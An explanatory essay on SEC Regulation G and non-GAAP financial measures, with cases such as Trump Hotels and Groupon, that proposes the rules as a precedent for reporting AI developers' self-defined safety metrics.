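# Non-GAAP Financial Measures and SEC Regulation G as a Precedent for Company-Defined AI Safety Metrics

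## Why companies publish their own profit figures, and why the SEC made a rule for them

Public companies in the United States must report their results under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the official rules for financial statements. Many also publish a second profit figure that they define themselves, called a non-GAAP measure, which often looks better. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, has allowed companies to publish these measures if they also show the closest official figure and a reconciliation, which is usually a table listing the adjustments between the two. The main rule is Regulation G.

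The SEC made its rule because companies were choosing the measures by which they were judged. Jack Ciesielski, who published an accounting newsletter, told Morgenson (2001) of the New York Times, "Everybody's picking the metric they will be judged on." Companies that build the most capable AI models are in much the same position today. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, choose or design many of the tests, and write the documents that report the results. Whether a similar rule could help with AI depends largely on what the SEC's rule was meant to fix.

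### The official figure and the company's version

GAAP includes rules on when a company may count a sale and when it must recognise that an asset has lost value. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body, sets these rules. Net income, the "bottom line", is a company's revenue minus all its expenses, including interest, taxes and one-off costs.

EBITDA, probably the best-known alternative, stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Depreciation and amortization spread the price of long-lived assets over the years they are used (depreciation for machines and buildings, amortization for patents and other intangibles), so they reduce profit even in years when the company spends no cash on those assets. EBITDA roughly measures what the operations earn before the costs of financing, tax and past investment. A company can calculate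 it from GAAP components, but it is not a GAAP figure.

A manager can have an honest reason to publish an adjusted profit figure. Suppose a manufacturer earns $100 million from its ordinary business and spends $30 million on closing a plant. Ignoring tax, its net income is $70 million, but the $100 million is a better guide to next year's profit unless the company closes a plant every year. The Journal of Accountancy gave another example in 2002, a change in the method of costing inventory, which can change reported profit even though the business is the same. Investors may also want adjusted figures. The finance chief of JDS Uniphase, a maker of fibre-optic equipment, said that investors had asked for the company's adjusted results (Liedtke, 2001, *Companies turn losses to profits with hypothetical accounting*).

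The weakness of these figures is that the company decides which expenses count as one-off. Chuck Hill of Thomson Financial/First Call, which collected analysts' profit forecasts, complained to Liedtke that slumping companies were leaving out inventory write-offs, normally a part of ongoing business. Morgenson reported that Yahoo and Cisco left out payroll taxes, which are a routine expense.

### "Pro forma" earnings in the boom and the crash

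In the 1990s these figures were called "pro forma" earnings. The term originally referred to what two merged companies would have earned had they been one business for the whole year. By the end of the decade it covered almost any profit figure that a company had adjusted. According to a May 2001 BusinessWeek article included in the Shareholder Forum's *NYSSA Forum Program* (2001), Yahoo was one of the first companies to emphasize such results. In January 1999 Yahoo presented a figure 35% better than GAAP by leaving out costs of buying other internet companies, and by April 2001 it was leaving out more items.

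The crash in technology shares greatly widened the gap between GAAP results and companies' own profit figures. *Corporate America's New Math* (Gillis, 2001) reported that Cisco had a GAAP loss of $2.7 billion for the first three months of 2001 but a profit of $230 million by its own measure. Liedtke added up the 2001 results of the 100 largest technology companies in Northern California and found a GAAP loss of $70.9 billion, compared with a profit of $10 billion on the companies' own figures. A year earlier, the same companies had shown profits of $22.3 billion under GAAP and $27.5 billion on their own figures, so the gap had grown from about $5 billion to about $81 billion. JDS Uniphase accounted for $50.6 billion of the 2001 GAAP loss, but the other 99 companies together still lost about $20 billion.

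These totals do not prove deceit, because most of the gap came from $82.8 billion in failed investments, layoffs and other special charges, and a defender could fairly call a crash of that size exceptional. But a write-down of a bad acquisition also shows that management overpaid, which an investor may want to hold against them. David Kathman, an analyst at Morningstar, told Liedtke that many companies did not want to answer for their losses. Where companies reported their losses also mattered. JDS Uniphase opened a news release with rising sales and put both its GAAP loss and its pro forma profit of $67 million deep inside.

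### A warning, and a first case

In 1973 the SEC warned against letting each company decide for itself how best to measure its performance and then present the result to shareholders "as Truth", a passage it quoted again in *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2002). Its next general warning, release 33-8039 of December 4, 2001, was milder. In it, the SEC acknowledged that pro forma figures can serve useful purposes, such as a fair comparison with the previous year, and noted that no rule forbade them (Federal Register, 2001). But it worried that the term "pro forma" had no defined meaning, which made it hard to compare one company with another or one quarter with the next.

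The SEC reminded companies that the laws against securities fraud covered these figures. It told them to explain the basis of each figure and to apply the same method to every period they compared. It warned that even literally true statements could mislead, for example if a company recast a loss as a profit without clearly explaining the nature and size of what it left out. But a figure would generally not count as misleading merely because it departed from GAAP, if the company disclosed in plain English how it had departed and by what amounts. This advice contained most of what the later rule would require. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Earnings Releases*, called the release a "yellow light" and considered it more tolerant than the SEC's earlier positions.

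Six weeks later the SEC brought what CNN/Money's *SEC cites Trump Hotels* (2002) described as the agency's first case over pro forma reporting. The facts are in the SEC's *In the Matter of Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, Inc.* (2002). On October 25, 1999, the casino company announced third-quarter net income of $14.0 million, before a one-time charge of $81.4 million for closing its Trump World's Fair property. At $0.63 a share, this beat the $0.54 that analysts expected. The company did not mention that the figure, which excluded the one-time charge, included a one-time gain. A restaurant, the All Star Café, had given up its lease at the Taj Mahal casino and left its fittings to the landlord, and under GAAP their value of $17.2 million counted as operating income.

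| Net income of Trump Hotels | Total | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1998 | $5.3 million | $0.24 |
| Third quarter of 1999, as announced (charge out, gain in) | $14.0 million | $0.63 |
| Third quarter of 1999, charge and gain both out | $3.0 million | $0.14 |
| Third quarter of 1999 under GAAP (charge and gain both in) | loss of $67.4 million | loss of $3.04 |

Without the gain, both revenue and profit had fallen from the year before, and the company had missed the forecast by a wide margin. The chief executive nonetheless attributed the results to better margins, lower marketing costs and higher non-casino sales. The company had just moved to a shorter release format with a single revenue line for each casino, so the gain did not show. The share price rose 7.8% on the day of the announcement. Three days later, analysts at Deutsche Banc Alex Brown told clients that roughly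 $0.47 of the $0.63 came from an accounting gain, a local newspaper ran the story, and the share price fell about 6%.

The SEC relied on Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, which required it to allege that the company had knowingly or recklessly misled investors on a material point. Trump Hotels settled without admitting or denying the findings and accepted an order not to violate the rule again. The company said it paid no monetary penalty.

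The financial data that came with the release included the official loss, so a careful reader could have seen both figures. A reconciliation would not have exposed the trick, because the gain was in both the GAAP figure and the company's figure, and a table of the differences between them would have listed only the closing charge. The SEC objected to the company's choice of what to exclude because, by announcing that it had left out a one-time charge, the company implied that no other large one-time item remained. Only a duty not to mislead covers that kind of conduct, which matters for anything modelled on the later rule.

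### Congress orders a rule, and the SEC chooses conditions over a ban

On July 30, 2002, President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a broad reform of corporate reporting. Section 401(b) directed the SEC to write rules for pro forma figures. Under these rules, a company's presentation must not contain or omit anything that makes the figure materially misleading, and the company must reconcile the figure with its results under GAAP. The Senate Banking Committee's reasoning, which the SEC reproduced in its proposal, was that a company that has to reconcile must publish the official figure at the same time, so investors can compare the two.

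The statute set a deadline of January 26, 2003, and the commissioners voted on January 15, according to the SEC (2003). The rules took effect on March 28. The agency replaced the term "pro forma", which its other rules already used for merger accounts, with "non-GAAP financial measure". Regulation G covers any public disclosure of material information that includes such a measure, including remarks on a conference call. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K adds stricter requirements for documents that companies file with the SEC.

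Neither Congress nor the SEC banned company-defined profit figures outright, and the SEC's rules became more permissive during drafting. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) records the changes. The agency dropped a proposed ban on per-share non-GAAP figures in filed documents after commenters objected that it would deprive investors of useful information. It exempted EBITDA from one of the new prohibitions because so many people already used it. It also left earnings releases mostly outside the stricter rules, since companies had warned that heavier liability would make them publish less. These changes can be read as sensible or as concessions to the companies the SEC regulates. Companies could still define their own measures, but the SEC now determined what they had to present alongside them. It could also bring a case for breach of Regulation G itself, as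 well as for fraud where the facts supported it.

The SEC estimated that compliance would cost companies $1,092,000 a year in total, or $78 each. It assumed that about 14,000 companies would each publish such figures six times a year, and that a junior accountant at $26 an hour would need half an hour each time. The estimate may well be low, but the reason for it is sound. Companies told the SEC that for past periods they usually had the GAAP figure at hand when they prepared their own, so the expensive work of agreeing on an official figure and calculating it was already done.

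### AI developers and the accounting analogy

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run evaluations before a release to test what a model can do and how it behaves. One evaluation might measure how often the model helps with a request for a dangerous recipe, and another how well it finds security holes in software. The developer reports the results and its safeguards in a system card. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) observed that work on AI transparency has focused on documents like these, which cover single models and systems, and less on formal company reports.

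A developer-defined metric is one for which the developer chose the test, its settings, the scoring or the threshold for concern. These choices can change the result greatly. Suppose a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests when a user asks once. If a user may try each request ten times, and each try is an independent draw, the share of requests that succeed at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A developer could defend reporting either figure for the same model, and there is no equivalent of net income that it must report alongside.

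In April 2023, Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, argued in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* that it would be impossible to regulate companies if each reported its finances in its own way. He wrote that AI had plenty of published principles but that they contained little detailed guidance. He wanted an equivalent of GAAP for AI and suggested calling it "Generally Accepted AI Principles". The AI Disclosures Project, which he leads with the economist Ilan Strauss at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), took up the idea in 2024. The SSRC describes the project's aim as a systematic framework for disclosure and auditing, modeled on the financial one.

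*One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes how slowly accounting standards developed. After the crash of 1929, accountants began to standardize methods that businesses had developed over centuries. Congress required regular, truthful reports in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 but left the details to the profession, which brought the work together under the FASB only in 1973. O'Reilly concluded that AI companies should first share the measures they already use to run their systems, and that it was too early to set standards.

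The project's experience supported his view. In August 2025, in a foreword to the reprint of O'Reilly's essay, the project conceded that it hadn't got very far at first because it struggled to find "a standard language for such a nascent technology". It had since turned to telemetry, the logs that companies' systems already record about their own operation, and to technical protocols with disclosure built in. Two months later, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that listed companies report AI incidents and risks to investors when these are material to the business. That approach largely avoids the need for a common measure of what a model can do.

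Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, addressed a smaller problem that is closer to the one the SEC faced. Some laws apply only to models above a certain development cost or amount of computing power, so a developer that decides for itself what to count could keep its model below the threshold. They proposed seven principles for counting standards that are harder to game.

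These proposals borrow from GAAP, the common standard, or from the general duty to inform investors. Regulation G is narrower because it governs departures from an existing standard, and no detailed proposal to apply it to AI safety metrics appears to have been published. One difficulty is that the FASB had been setting accounting standards for thirty years when the SEC told companies to reconcile their own figures to the official ones. AI developers already have their own figures, but most of these have no official counterpart.

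## How reconciliation works

The SEC's *Regulation G* has three sections (17 CFR 244.100 to 244.102). The first contains the two duties that Congress ordered. A company must reconcile its non-GAAP measure to the "most directly comparable" GAAP measure, and it must not mislead. These duties apply only when the company publishes material information, roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important. Under section 244.102, breaching the rule is not by itself securities fraud, but a company that complies can still face a fraud case.

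### Who must reconcile, and which figures

The duties apply to companies whose securities are registered under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, broadly those listed on a US exchange, and to others that must file regular reports under the Act. Mutual funds and other registered investment companies are exempt. The duties also apply to anyone who speaks for the company, such as a finance chief who gives a non-GAAP figure in an interview. The SEC explained in 2003 that an employee who leaks a figure in breach of trust does not count as speaking for the company.

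Regulation G exempts a foreign company if its securities trade outside the United States, its measure does not derive from US GAAP, and it publishes the figure abroad, even when American journalists have access to it. A separate exemption applies to merger communications covered by the SEC's merger rules.

Regulation G does not cover private companies, even those preparing to go public. Item 10(e) applies to them sooner because, as the law firm Cooley points out, it covers documents rather than persons. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of its first public offering, had to include a reconciliation of its adjusted profit figures even though the company had no listed shares. Regulation G would not have applied if Anthropic had put the same figures on its website a year earlier.

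Section 244.101 defines a non-GAAP financial measure as a number for a company's past or future performance, financial position or cash flow that leaves out an amount included in the closest GAAP measure, or includes an amount that measure leaves out. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of published answers in which staff explain how they interpret the rules, counts EBITDA as a non-GAAP measure, along with revenue recalculated at constant exchange rates, which multinationals use to remove the effect of currency swings.

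The definition of a non-GAAP financial measure excludes operating statistics such as unit sales, subscribers or employees. It also excludes ratios calculated only from GAAP figures and operating statistics, such as GAAP sales per square foot. Operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue, falls within the definition only if at least one of those two numbers does not follow GAAP. Figures that a regulator requires a company to publish, such as a bank's capital, are also excluded. The SEC staff read that exception narrowly, so a company that follows a regulator's optional guidance must still reconcile the figure.

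Regulation G's definition of a non-GAAP measure depends on an existing set of official accounts. When the SEC estimated the cost of the rule, it said that any measure that triggers the rule must by definition derive from a GAAP measure. GAAP contains no count of subscribers, so a company can define "subscriber" as broadly as it likes without having to reconcile the count to anything.

### Choosing the official figure

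The company chooses which GAAP measure to reconcile to. The SEC declined to define "most directly comparable" because it thought companies needed some flexibility, but it gave general guidance. Performance measures should be reconciled to net income or income from continuing operations, and measures of liquidity, meaning the cash that a business generates, should be reconciled to amounts from the cash flow statement. A company that publishes a ratio containing a non-GAAP figure must reconcile that figure and also show the ratio calculated from GAAP figures.

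Management usually decides whether its measure shows performance or liquidity, and SEC staff have generally accepted the decision. Deloitte's *Reconciliation Requirement* lists some signs that may lead them to question it. One is that reconciling a performance measure to net income takes many non-cash adjustments, while reconciling it to operating cash flow would take only one or two. A company may have a motive to call its measure a performance measure, because the SEC prohibits per-share figures for liquidity measures but allows them for performance measures.

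Under SEC staff guidance, a company that presents EBITDA as a performance measure must reconcile it to net income, not to operating income, which is profit before interest, tax and most financial gains and losses. The two can differ greatly. In the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million but a net loss of $80,748 million. Most of the difference was a non-cash charge of $72,388 million on convertible notes and similar instruments, which had become more valuable as the company's valuation rose. By its own adjusted measures, Anthropic had operating income of $1,618 million and net income of $2,671 million.

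The gap between the official and adjusted figures is therefore about $2.3 billion at the operating level and $83.4 billion at the level of net income. A reader who saw only the operating figures would not learn of the charge, though the smaller gap is arguably a better guide to the business, since the charge reflects investors' enthusiasm and not the cost of running models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put the official net loss in the headline. Even if the adjusted figure excludes the whole charge, other adjustments netting to about $11 billion must lie between the net loss and the adjusted net income, and a reader needs an itemised table to identify them.

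Sometimes a company's accounts don't include the GAAP figure that most naturally corresponds to its own measure. Deloitte gives the example of utilities and oil and gas companies that publish a self-defined margin, although their income statements have no line for gross margin (sales minus the cost of what was sold). Such a company should consider calculating a "fully loaded" gross margin, which includes every cost that GAAP would assign to it, and starting the reconciliation there. SEC staff have made at least one exception, allowing a financial technology company that could not reasonably allocate its costs to start from operating income instead. The starting figure therefore need not already appear in the company's accounts, but it must be calculated according to GAAP.

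### From a loss of 40 to a profit of 45

Regulation G requires a reconciliation by "schedule or other clearly understandable method", and it must be quantitative for past periods. SEC staff expect the table to begin with the GAAP figure. Each adjustment needs its own amount and a label with enough detail to explain its nature. Tax effects need a separate line, so a company that spent $12 million on closing offices and saved $3 million in tax cannot list only $9 million "net of tax". *Regulation G (Non-GAAP Disclosures) Guide* (Shuman, 2024) notes that there is no exemption for small differences.

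Item 10(e) also requires management to explain why the measure is useful to investors. The SEC wants this explanation to be specific to the company and its business, and does not accept "analysts use it" as the only reason.

A hypothetical software company has a net loss of $40 million and wants to publish adjusted EBITDA, which is EBITDA with further adjustments that the company chooses.

| Line | Amount ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
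|---|---|---|
| Net loss under GAAP | −40 | −40 |
| Add back interest | 10 | −30 |
| Add back tax | 2 | −28 |
| Add back depreciation and amortization | 18 | −10 (EBITDA) |
| Add back stock pay | 35 | 25 |
| Add back restructuring | 12 | 37 |
| Add back acquisition costs | 8 | 45 (adjusted EBITDA) |

The first three additions follow from the definition of EBITDA and still leave a loss of $10 million. The company chose the other three, which turn that loss into a profit of $45 million. The largest of these is stock pay. The company pays part of its employees' wages in shares, which uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business.

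Suppose a reader has noticed that this company restructures something nearly every year. She regards restructuring as a normal cost, so she subtracts the $12 million from the adjusted figure and gets 45 − 12 = $33 million. Another reader accepts the restructuring adjustment but considers stock pay a wage like any other, and gets 45 − 35 = $10 million. A third rejects both adjustments and gets a loss of $2 million. All three can do this using only the table.

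The table also helps readers compare companies. A competitor might report adjusted EBITDA of $20 million, making the same adjustments except that it treats stock pay as an expense. The first company's headline figure is more than twice as large, but deducting its stock pay reduces it to $10 million, half the competitor's figure. Readers can make this comparison even if the companies define the measure differently, as long as both publish their tables.

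### What makes the table informative

Readers can do this because the GAAP figure exists before the company designs its own measure and follows rules the company did not write. An outside auditor also examines the annual figure. A company can present other numbers alongside a net loss, but it has little freedom to change the loss itself.

The steps are also amounts in the same unit, and they add up, so a reader can reverse any of them, in any order, without changing the others. For example, the restructuring cost $12 million whether or not she accepts the adjustment for stock pay. This is not true of many other quantities. An AI model may answer a larger share of dangerous requests when testers allow ten attempts instead of one. If the size of that increase depends on what else the testers changed, there is no fixed amount to subtract.

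Readers can also add up the adjustments to check that none is missing. In the example, they must total exactly $85 million, the difference between −$40 million and $45 million, so omitting one would leave a visible error in the sum. This check covers only the differences between the two figures, so it would not have revealed the lease gain at Trump Hotels.

A reader also cannot tell from a single table whether the restructuring will recur, so she needs the tables from earlier years. If they show restructuring lines of $9 million, $14 million and $12 million in three successive years, she has good grounds for undoing the adjustment. The comparison depends on the company calculating its measure the same way each year. The SEC did not adopt a rule requiring consistency, but it warned that a company that changes its method without fully describing the change may breach the duty not to mislead.

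### Figures given aloud, and forecasts

When an executive mentions adjusted EBITDA on a conference call, a note to Regulation G lets the company put the GAAP figure and the reconciliation on its website instead of reading them out. They must be there when the executive speaks, and the presentation must tell listeners where to find them. The SEC suggested keeping them online for at least twelve months. If a figure comes up unexpectedly in an answer to an analyst, SEC staff guidance on a related rule for earnings calls allows the company to post the information promptly afterwards. This is practical, but someone who only listens to the call may hear just the company's own number.

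The requirement is looser for forecasts, which need a quantitative reconciliation only "to the extent available without unreasonable efforts". A company that relies on this exception must disclose that it cannot provide the GAAP forecast, give whatever reconciling information it can obtain without unreasonable effort, identify what is missing, and disclose how significant the missing information is likely to be.

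There are good reasons for the exception. One company told the SEC that it could not confidently predict gains and losses on investments or on selling businesses, or the effects of accounting changes, all of which it left out of its own measure. Three companies that published such forecasts said that they could describe the missing items in words, but might stop publishing the forecasts if they had to put numbers on all of them. The SEC originally proposed that the exception not cover documents filed with it, but dropped that limit after commenters objected.

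Without a full reconciliation, the reader cannot see the GAAP figure behind the forecast. Suppose the software company forecasts adjusted EBITDA of $60 million for next year, up from $45 million, and explains that it cannot predict stock pay or restructuring costs. If the adjustments again total $85 million, its net loss will shrink from $40 million to $25 million. If they total $120 million, the net loss will grow to $60 million. The forecast is consistent with both outcomes, and the reader has only the company's description of the missing items as a guide. The company should at least give the amounts it can foresee, which will often include interest and depreciation.

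Some companies publish non-GAAP forecasts without any reconciliation. Stout, a financial advisory firm, found examples in its review of recent comment letters, in which SEC staff question companies about their disclosures. In 2024 the SEC also amended Item 10(b), its policy on projections in filings. According to Shuman, a company that includes a non-GAAP projection should now define the measure, describe the closest GAAP measure and explain why it chose its own. These explanations may well help, but they do not give readers a forecast of the GAAP measure.

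### Vague lines and unaudited steps

Even for past results, a reconciliation table can add up correctly and still give the reader very little information. In one letter that Stout describes, the SEC staff challenged an $18 million adjustment labelled "Other", which the company had explained only as "items not indicative of ongoing business". That explanation added almost nothing, since every adjustment of this kind rests on the claim that the item is not part of ongoing business. The staff demanded a breakdown of each component.

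If the software company in the invented example had combined restructuring and acquisition costs into "Other, $20 million", the table would still reconcile −40 to 45 correctly. But a reader who wanted to reverse the restructuring adjustment could no longer calculate the resulting figure of 33. She would know only that it was between 25 and 45, assuming "Other" contained only costs. If it instead combined $30 million of costs with a $10 million gain, reversing the adjustment for costs alone would lower the figure to 15.

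Even a precisely labeled adjustment can be disputed. Stout describes a company that treated a large inventory charge as non-recurring. SEC staff asked why the company could not have sold the goods to another customer or used them some other way. The table showed the amount, but the dispute was over the facts behind it, which outside readers usually cannot check.

US rules keep non-GAAP measures out of the part of the accounts that auditors examine, even though an auditor might be able to check them. Item 10(e) prohibits companies from presenting these measures in their GAAP financial statements or the accompanying notes, as the Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators* explains. This stops a company from giving its own figure the authority of the official ones. It also means that the auditor's opinion covers the GAAP figure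 on the first line of the reconciliation but not the company's choice of adjustments below it.

In 2023 the SEC charged DXC Technology, an information technology company, over one of the adjustments in its reconciliation. According to Cooley's summary of the case, DXC's adjusted net income excluded the costs of acquisitions, spin-offs and integrating businesses, which many investors would accept. But over several reporting periods the company negligently included tens of millions of dollars of other expenses in the same category, which raised its adjusted profit. The table still added up, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would not have found the error. DXC had no policy on non-GAAP measures and no formal guidance on which costs belonged in the category.

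Shuman notes that the New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to review the type and presentation of information in earnings releases, paying particular attention to adjusted figures. This internal check is considerably weaker than an audit because the directors depend largely on what management tells them.

Accounting rules used outside the United States will soon take the opposite approach. From 2027, a new international standard, IFRS 18, will require companies to disclose information about many of their self-defined performance measures in a note to the financial statements, which brings that information within the audit. *CSA Requests Comments On Proposed Amendments To Non-GAAP And Other Financial Measures* (Osler, 2025) describes a problem this creates in Canada. Securities regulators there had defined a non-GAAP measure as one that does not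 appear in the financial statements. The new standard would therefore have removed some of these measures from their rules, so the regulators have proposed a new definition that keeps them in.

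## Limits on what may be left out, how it is labelled and what comes first

A figure can be misleading even when its reconciliation is complete and correct. Rule 100(b) of Regulation G, which prohibits misleading measures, covers such cases. It applies to the measure together with the information around it, so a figure that would mislead on its own can sometimes comply if it is explained well.

Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K adds more specific requirements. A company that reports a non-GAAP measure must present the closest GAAP measure "with equal or greater prominence" (Deloitte, *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*) and explain why the non-GAAP measure is useful. According to the National Law Review, both duties apply to the documents companies file with the SEC and to the earnings releases they submit under Item 2.02 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting news between regular reports.

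News accounts sometimes attribute the prominence rule to Regulation G, as *SEC Officials* (Ho, 2025) did, but Regulation G does not contain it. An executive who mentions adjusted profit in a television interview must make the GAAP figure and the reconciliation available, but no rule requires her to give the GAAP figure equal emphasis. The requirements apply to a listed company as follows.

| Requirement | Any public statement | Earnings release under Item 2.02 | Filed document |
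|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile to the closest GAAP measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the GAAP measure equal or greater prominence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explain why the measure is useful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pass a two-year test before calling an item non-recurring | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid titles confusingly similar to GAAP titles | No | No | Yes |

### The two-year test

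In a filed document, a company may not adjust a performance measure for an item it describes as non-recurring, infrequent or unusual if a similar item occurred within the previous two years or is reasonably likely to occur within the next two. The software company in the earlier example restructured nearly every year, so it could not call its latest $12 million of restructuring costs non-recurring.

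The company could still leave out the $12 million. In Question 102.03 of their interpretations, the SEC staff explain that the ban depends on how the company describes the item. This test is precise, but a company can avoid it by dropping one word from the description. If it labels the line "restructuring" and makes no claim about how often it restructures, it may exclude the cost every year, as long as the measure meets the other requirements.

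### How the staff's interpretations developed

Most of the detail on what counts as misleading comes from these interpretations, which the staff have revised several times. FindLaw's *Regulation G and Item 10(e) of regulation S-K* describes the first set of answers, which the staff issued on June 12, 2003. The staff issued a new set in January 2010. Some of its answers were lenient, such as one that allows a company to publish a measure that its managers do not use in running the business.

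The staff took a harder line in 2016. On May 5, Wesley Bricker, the SEC's deputy chief accountant, criticised companies for cherry-picking their adjustments, removing normal cash operating expenses and inventing their own accounting principles. On May 17 the staff published general answers on each of these practices, along with a long list of practices that breach the prominence rule. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2016) circulated a marked-up copy showing companies what had changed.

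The narrower updates of October 2017 and April 2018 dealt with forecasts in mergers. For example, forecasts that a company has shared with bidders do not count as non-GAAP measures if the company must then publish them under the law on misleading disclosure. On December 13, 2022, the SEC staff returned to the general questions, clarifying two answers, adding two and expanding the one on prominence. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2023) understood the staff to be stressing that whether an adjustment misleads depends on the company's own facts and circumstances.

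### Groupon leaves out its marketing costs

The best-known dispute over an exclusion predates most of these answers. Groupon sold discount vouchers for local businesses and spent heavily on online advertising to find subscribers. On June 2, 2011, it filed to sell shares to the public. Its registration statement, the *S-1*, presented "adjusted consolidated segment operating income", or adjusted CSOI, as one of its three key financial metrics. This measure excluded online marketing, stock-based pay and acquisition costs.

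| $ million, rounded | 2010 | First quarter of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from operations under GAAP | −420.3 | −117.1 |
| Add back online marketing | 241.5 | 179.9 |
| Add back stock pay | 36.2 | 18.9 |
| Add back acquisition-related costs | 203.2 | 0 |
| Adjusted CSOI | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Adjusted CSOI if online marketing stays in | −181.0 | −98.3 |

Groupon did not include the last line, but any reader could calculate it from the reconciliation. The company also disclosed that adjusted CSOI did not reflect the cash it was spending to acquire subscribers. Judged only on its reconciliation, this was a good disclosure.

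Groupon argued in its defence that most of the online marketing paid for growth, and that the company could choose how much growth to buy. It cited the second quarter of 2010, when it spent $18.0 million on online marketing to acquire North American subscribers, who brought in $61.7 million in gross profit over the four quarters to March 2011. On this view, the marketing was like buying a factory, and charging all of it against one quarter's profit made the business look worse than it was. The argument has some merit, but under GAAP the cost of a factory eventually reduces profit through depreciation, whereas adjusted CSOI never counted the online marketing.

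A later SEC comment to Groupon put its online marketing spending at $345.1 million for the first half of 2011, well above the total for 2010. *Is Groupon That Big a Deal?* rejected the premise that the expense was non-recurring, because Morningstar's analysts expected that Groupon would have to keep advertising to support customers' purchases.

On June 29, the SEC staff first asked Groupon to justify the exclusion, according to Audit Analytics' *Non-GAAP Measures*. Groupon replied that it had left out only the cost of acquiring new subscribers. It also added a warning that investors should not use adjusted CSOI to value the company. But in a letter of July 22, reproduced in Groupon's *Correspondence with SEC* (2011), the staff called the exclusion "potentially misleading" and told the company to remove it. They also wanted the $18.0 million example taken out of the prospectus summary because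 it needed so much explanation to put into context.

On August 10 Groupon withdrew adjusted CSOI from its formal presentation of results. The amended filing used a version of CSOI that counted marketing costs, and this one change turned a profit into a loss. Accounting Today's *Groupon Adjusts Controversial Accounting Measures* reported the loss as $181.0 million for 2010 and $160.6 million for the first half of 2011.

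The filing still included the old measure in a letter from the chief executive, Andrew Mason. Mason wrote that the cost of acquiring subscribers would end after the period of rapid expansion. On August 19 the staff asked whether Groupon expected its "largest recurring operating expense", apart from the cost of goods sold, to fall to zero. Groupon replied on September 23, claiming only that the cost would decline significantly. It pointed out that about 40% of its subscriber growth already came from word of mouth, and it defended the reference to adjusted CSOI as a key metric that management used internally.

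Ribstein (2011), in *Groupon's tmi*, questioned the SEC's objection and cited the warnings Groupon had added. His doubt is reasonable, because the company had hidden nothing and a reader could reverse the adjustment with one subtraction. The staff were concerned that the headline figure implied a business's main way of finding customers need not count as a cost of doing business.

Vonage, which sold telephone service over the internet, met the same objection a year later. Its "pre-marketing operating income" left out certain marketing costs, customer equipment, shipping and the direct cost of goods sold. According to Audit Analytics, Vonage argued that the measure helped investors judge the profitability of its existing customers, but agreed to drop it.

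In 2016 the staff put this position in writing as Question 100.01. A performance measure could mislead if it leaves out normal, recurring, cash operating expenses that the business needs to operate. The 2022 revision added that an expense counts as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. To decide whether an expense is normal, the staff consider factors such as the company's strategy, industry and sources of revenue. Question 100.01 covers only cash expenses, so it does not apply to the software company's largest exclusion, $35 million of stock pay. The general duty not to mislead still applies to that exclusion.

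### Inconsistent, one-sided and tailored measures

Question 100.02 covers changes in how a company calculates a measure from one period to the next. Suppose a company earns $50 million before legal costs in each of two years, and its legal costs rise from $5 million to $15 million. If it counts those costs in the first year and excludes them in the second, its measure rises from $45 million to $50 million. If it counts them in both years, the measure falls from $45 million to $35 million. A company that changes its method must disclose the change and explain the reasons, and if the effect is large enough it may have to recalculate the earlier year.

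This requirement only involves comparing a company's figure with its own earlier figures, so it could work for a number with no official counterpart, such as a subscriber count or the score on an AI developer's own safety test. For the safety test, the developer would still need to be able to run the new version on the old model.

Under Question 100.03, a company could breach Rule 100(b) if it excludes non-recurring charges from a non-GAAP measure but keeps non-recurring gains from the same period. Trump Hotels made this kind of selective adjustment in its 1999 earnings release.

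Question 100.04 covers what the staff call "individually tailored" accounting. An ordinary adjustment removes an amount the company has recorded under GAAP, such as a restructuring cost. A tailored measure replaces the GAAP rule for when to record an amount or how to calculate it. Suppose a customer pays $120 on October 1 for a one-year software subscription. By December 31 the company has delivered three months of service, so it has earned $30 under GAAP. A measure that counts the full $120 when the company sends the bill includes $90 for service it has yet to provide. If new subscriptions are growing quickly, the measure will be much higher than GAAP revenue.

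The SEC staff's 2016 answer mainly covered revenue of this kind. The 2022 version added measures that switch from accrual accounting, which records income and costs when they arise, to recording them when cash changes hands. It also added measures that reverse the GAAP treatment of a middleman's sales. If a travel site sells a hotel room for $200 and keeps $30, GAAP determines whether its revenue is $200 or $30, and the site should not publish a "non-GAAP revenue" based on the other figure.

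The choice can matter a great deal. Groupon's official accounts first reported 2010 revenue of $713.4 million, before deducting the merchants' share of voucher sales. In September 2011 the company changed those accounts to report revenue after that deduction. If companies could make this choice for themselves in a non-GAAP measure, they would in effect be writing their own accounting rules, with no auditor to check how they applied them.

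### Labels

The ban on confusingly similar titles in Item 10(e) applies only to filed documents. In Question 100.05, added in 2022, the staff applied much the same restriction to all public statements by treating a bad label as misleading under Rule 100(b). A company breaches the rule if it subtracts certain expenses from revenue and calls the result "net revenue", or publishes a "gross profit" calculated differently from the GAAP figure of that name. The staff write that these examples "would violate" the rule, whereas in most of their other answers they write only that a practice "could" or "may" mislead.

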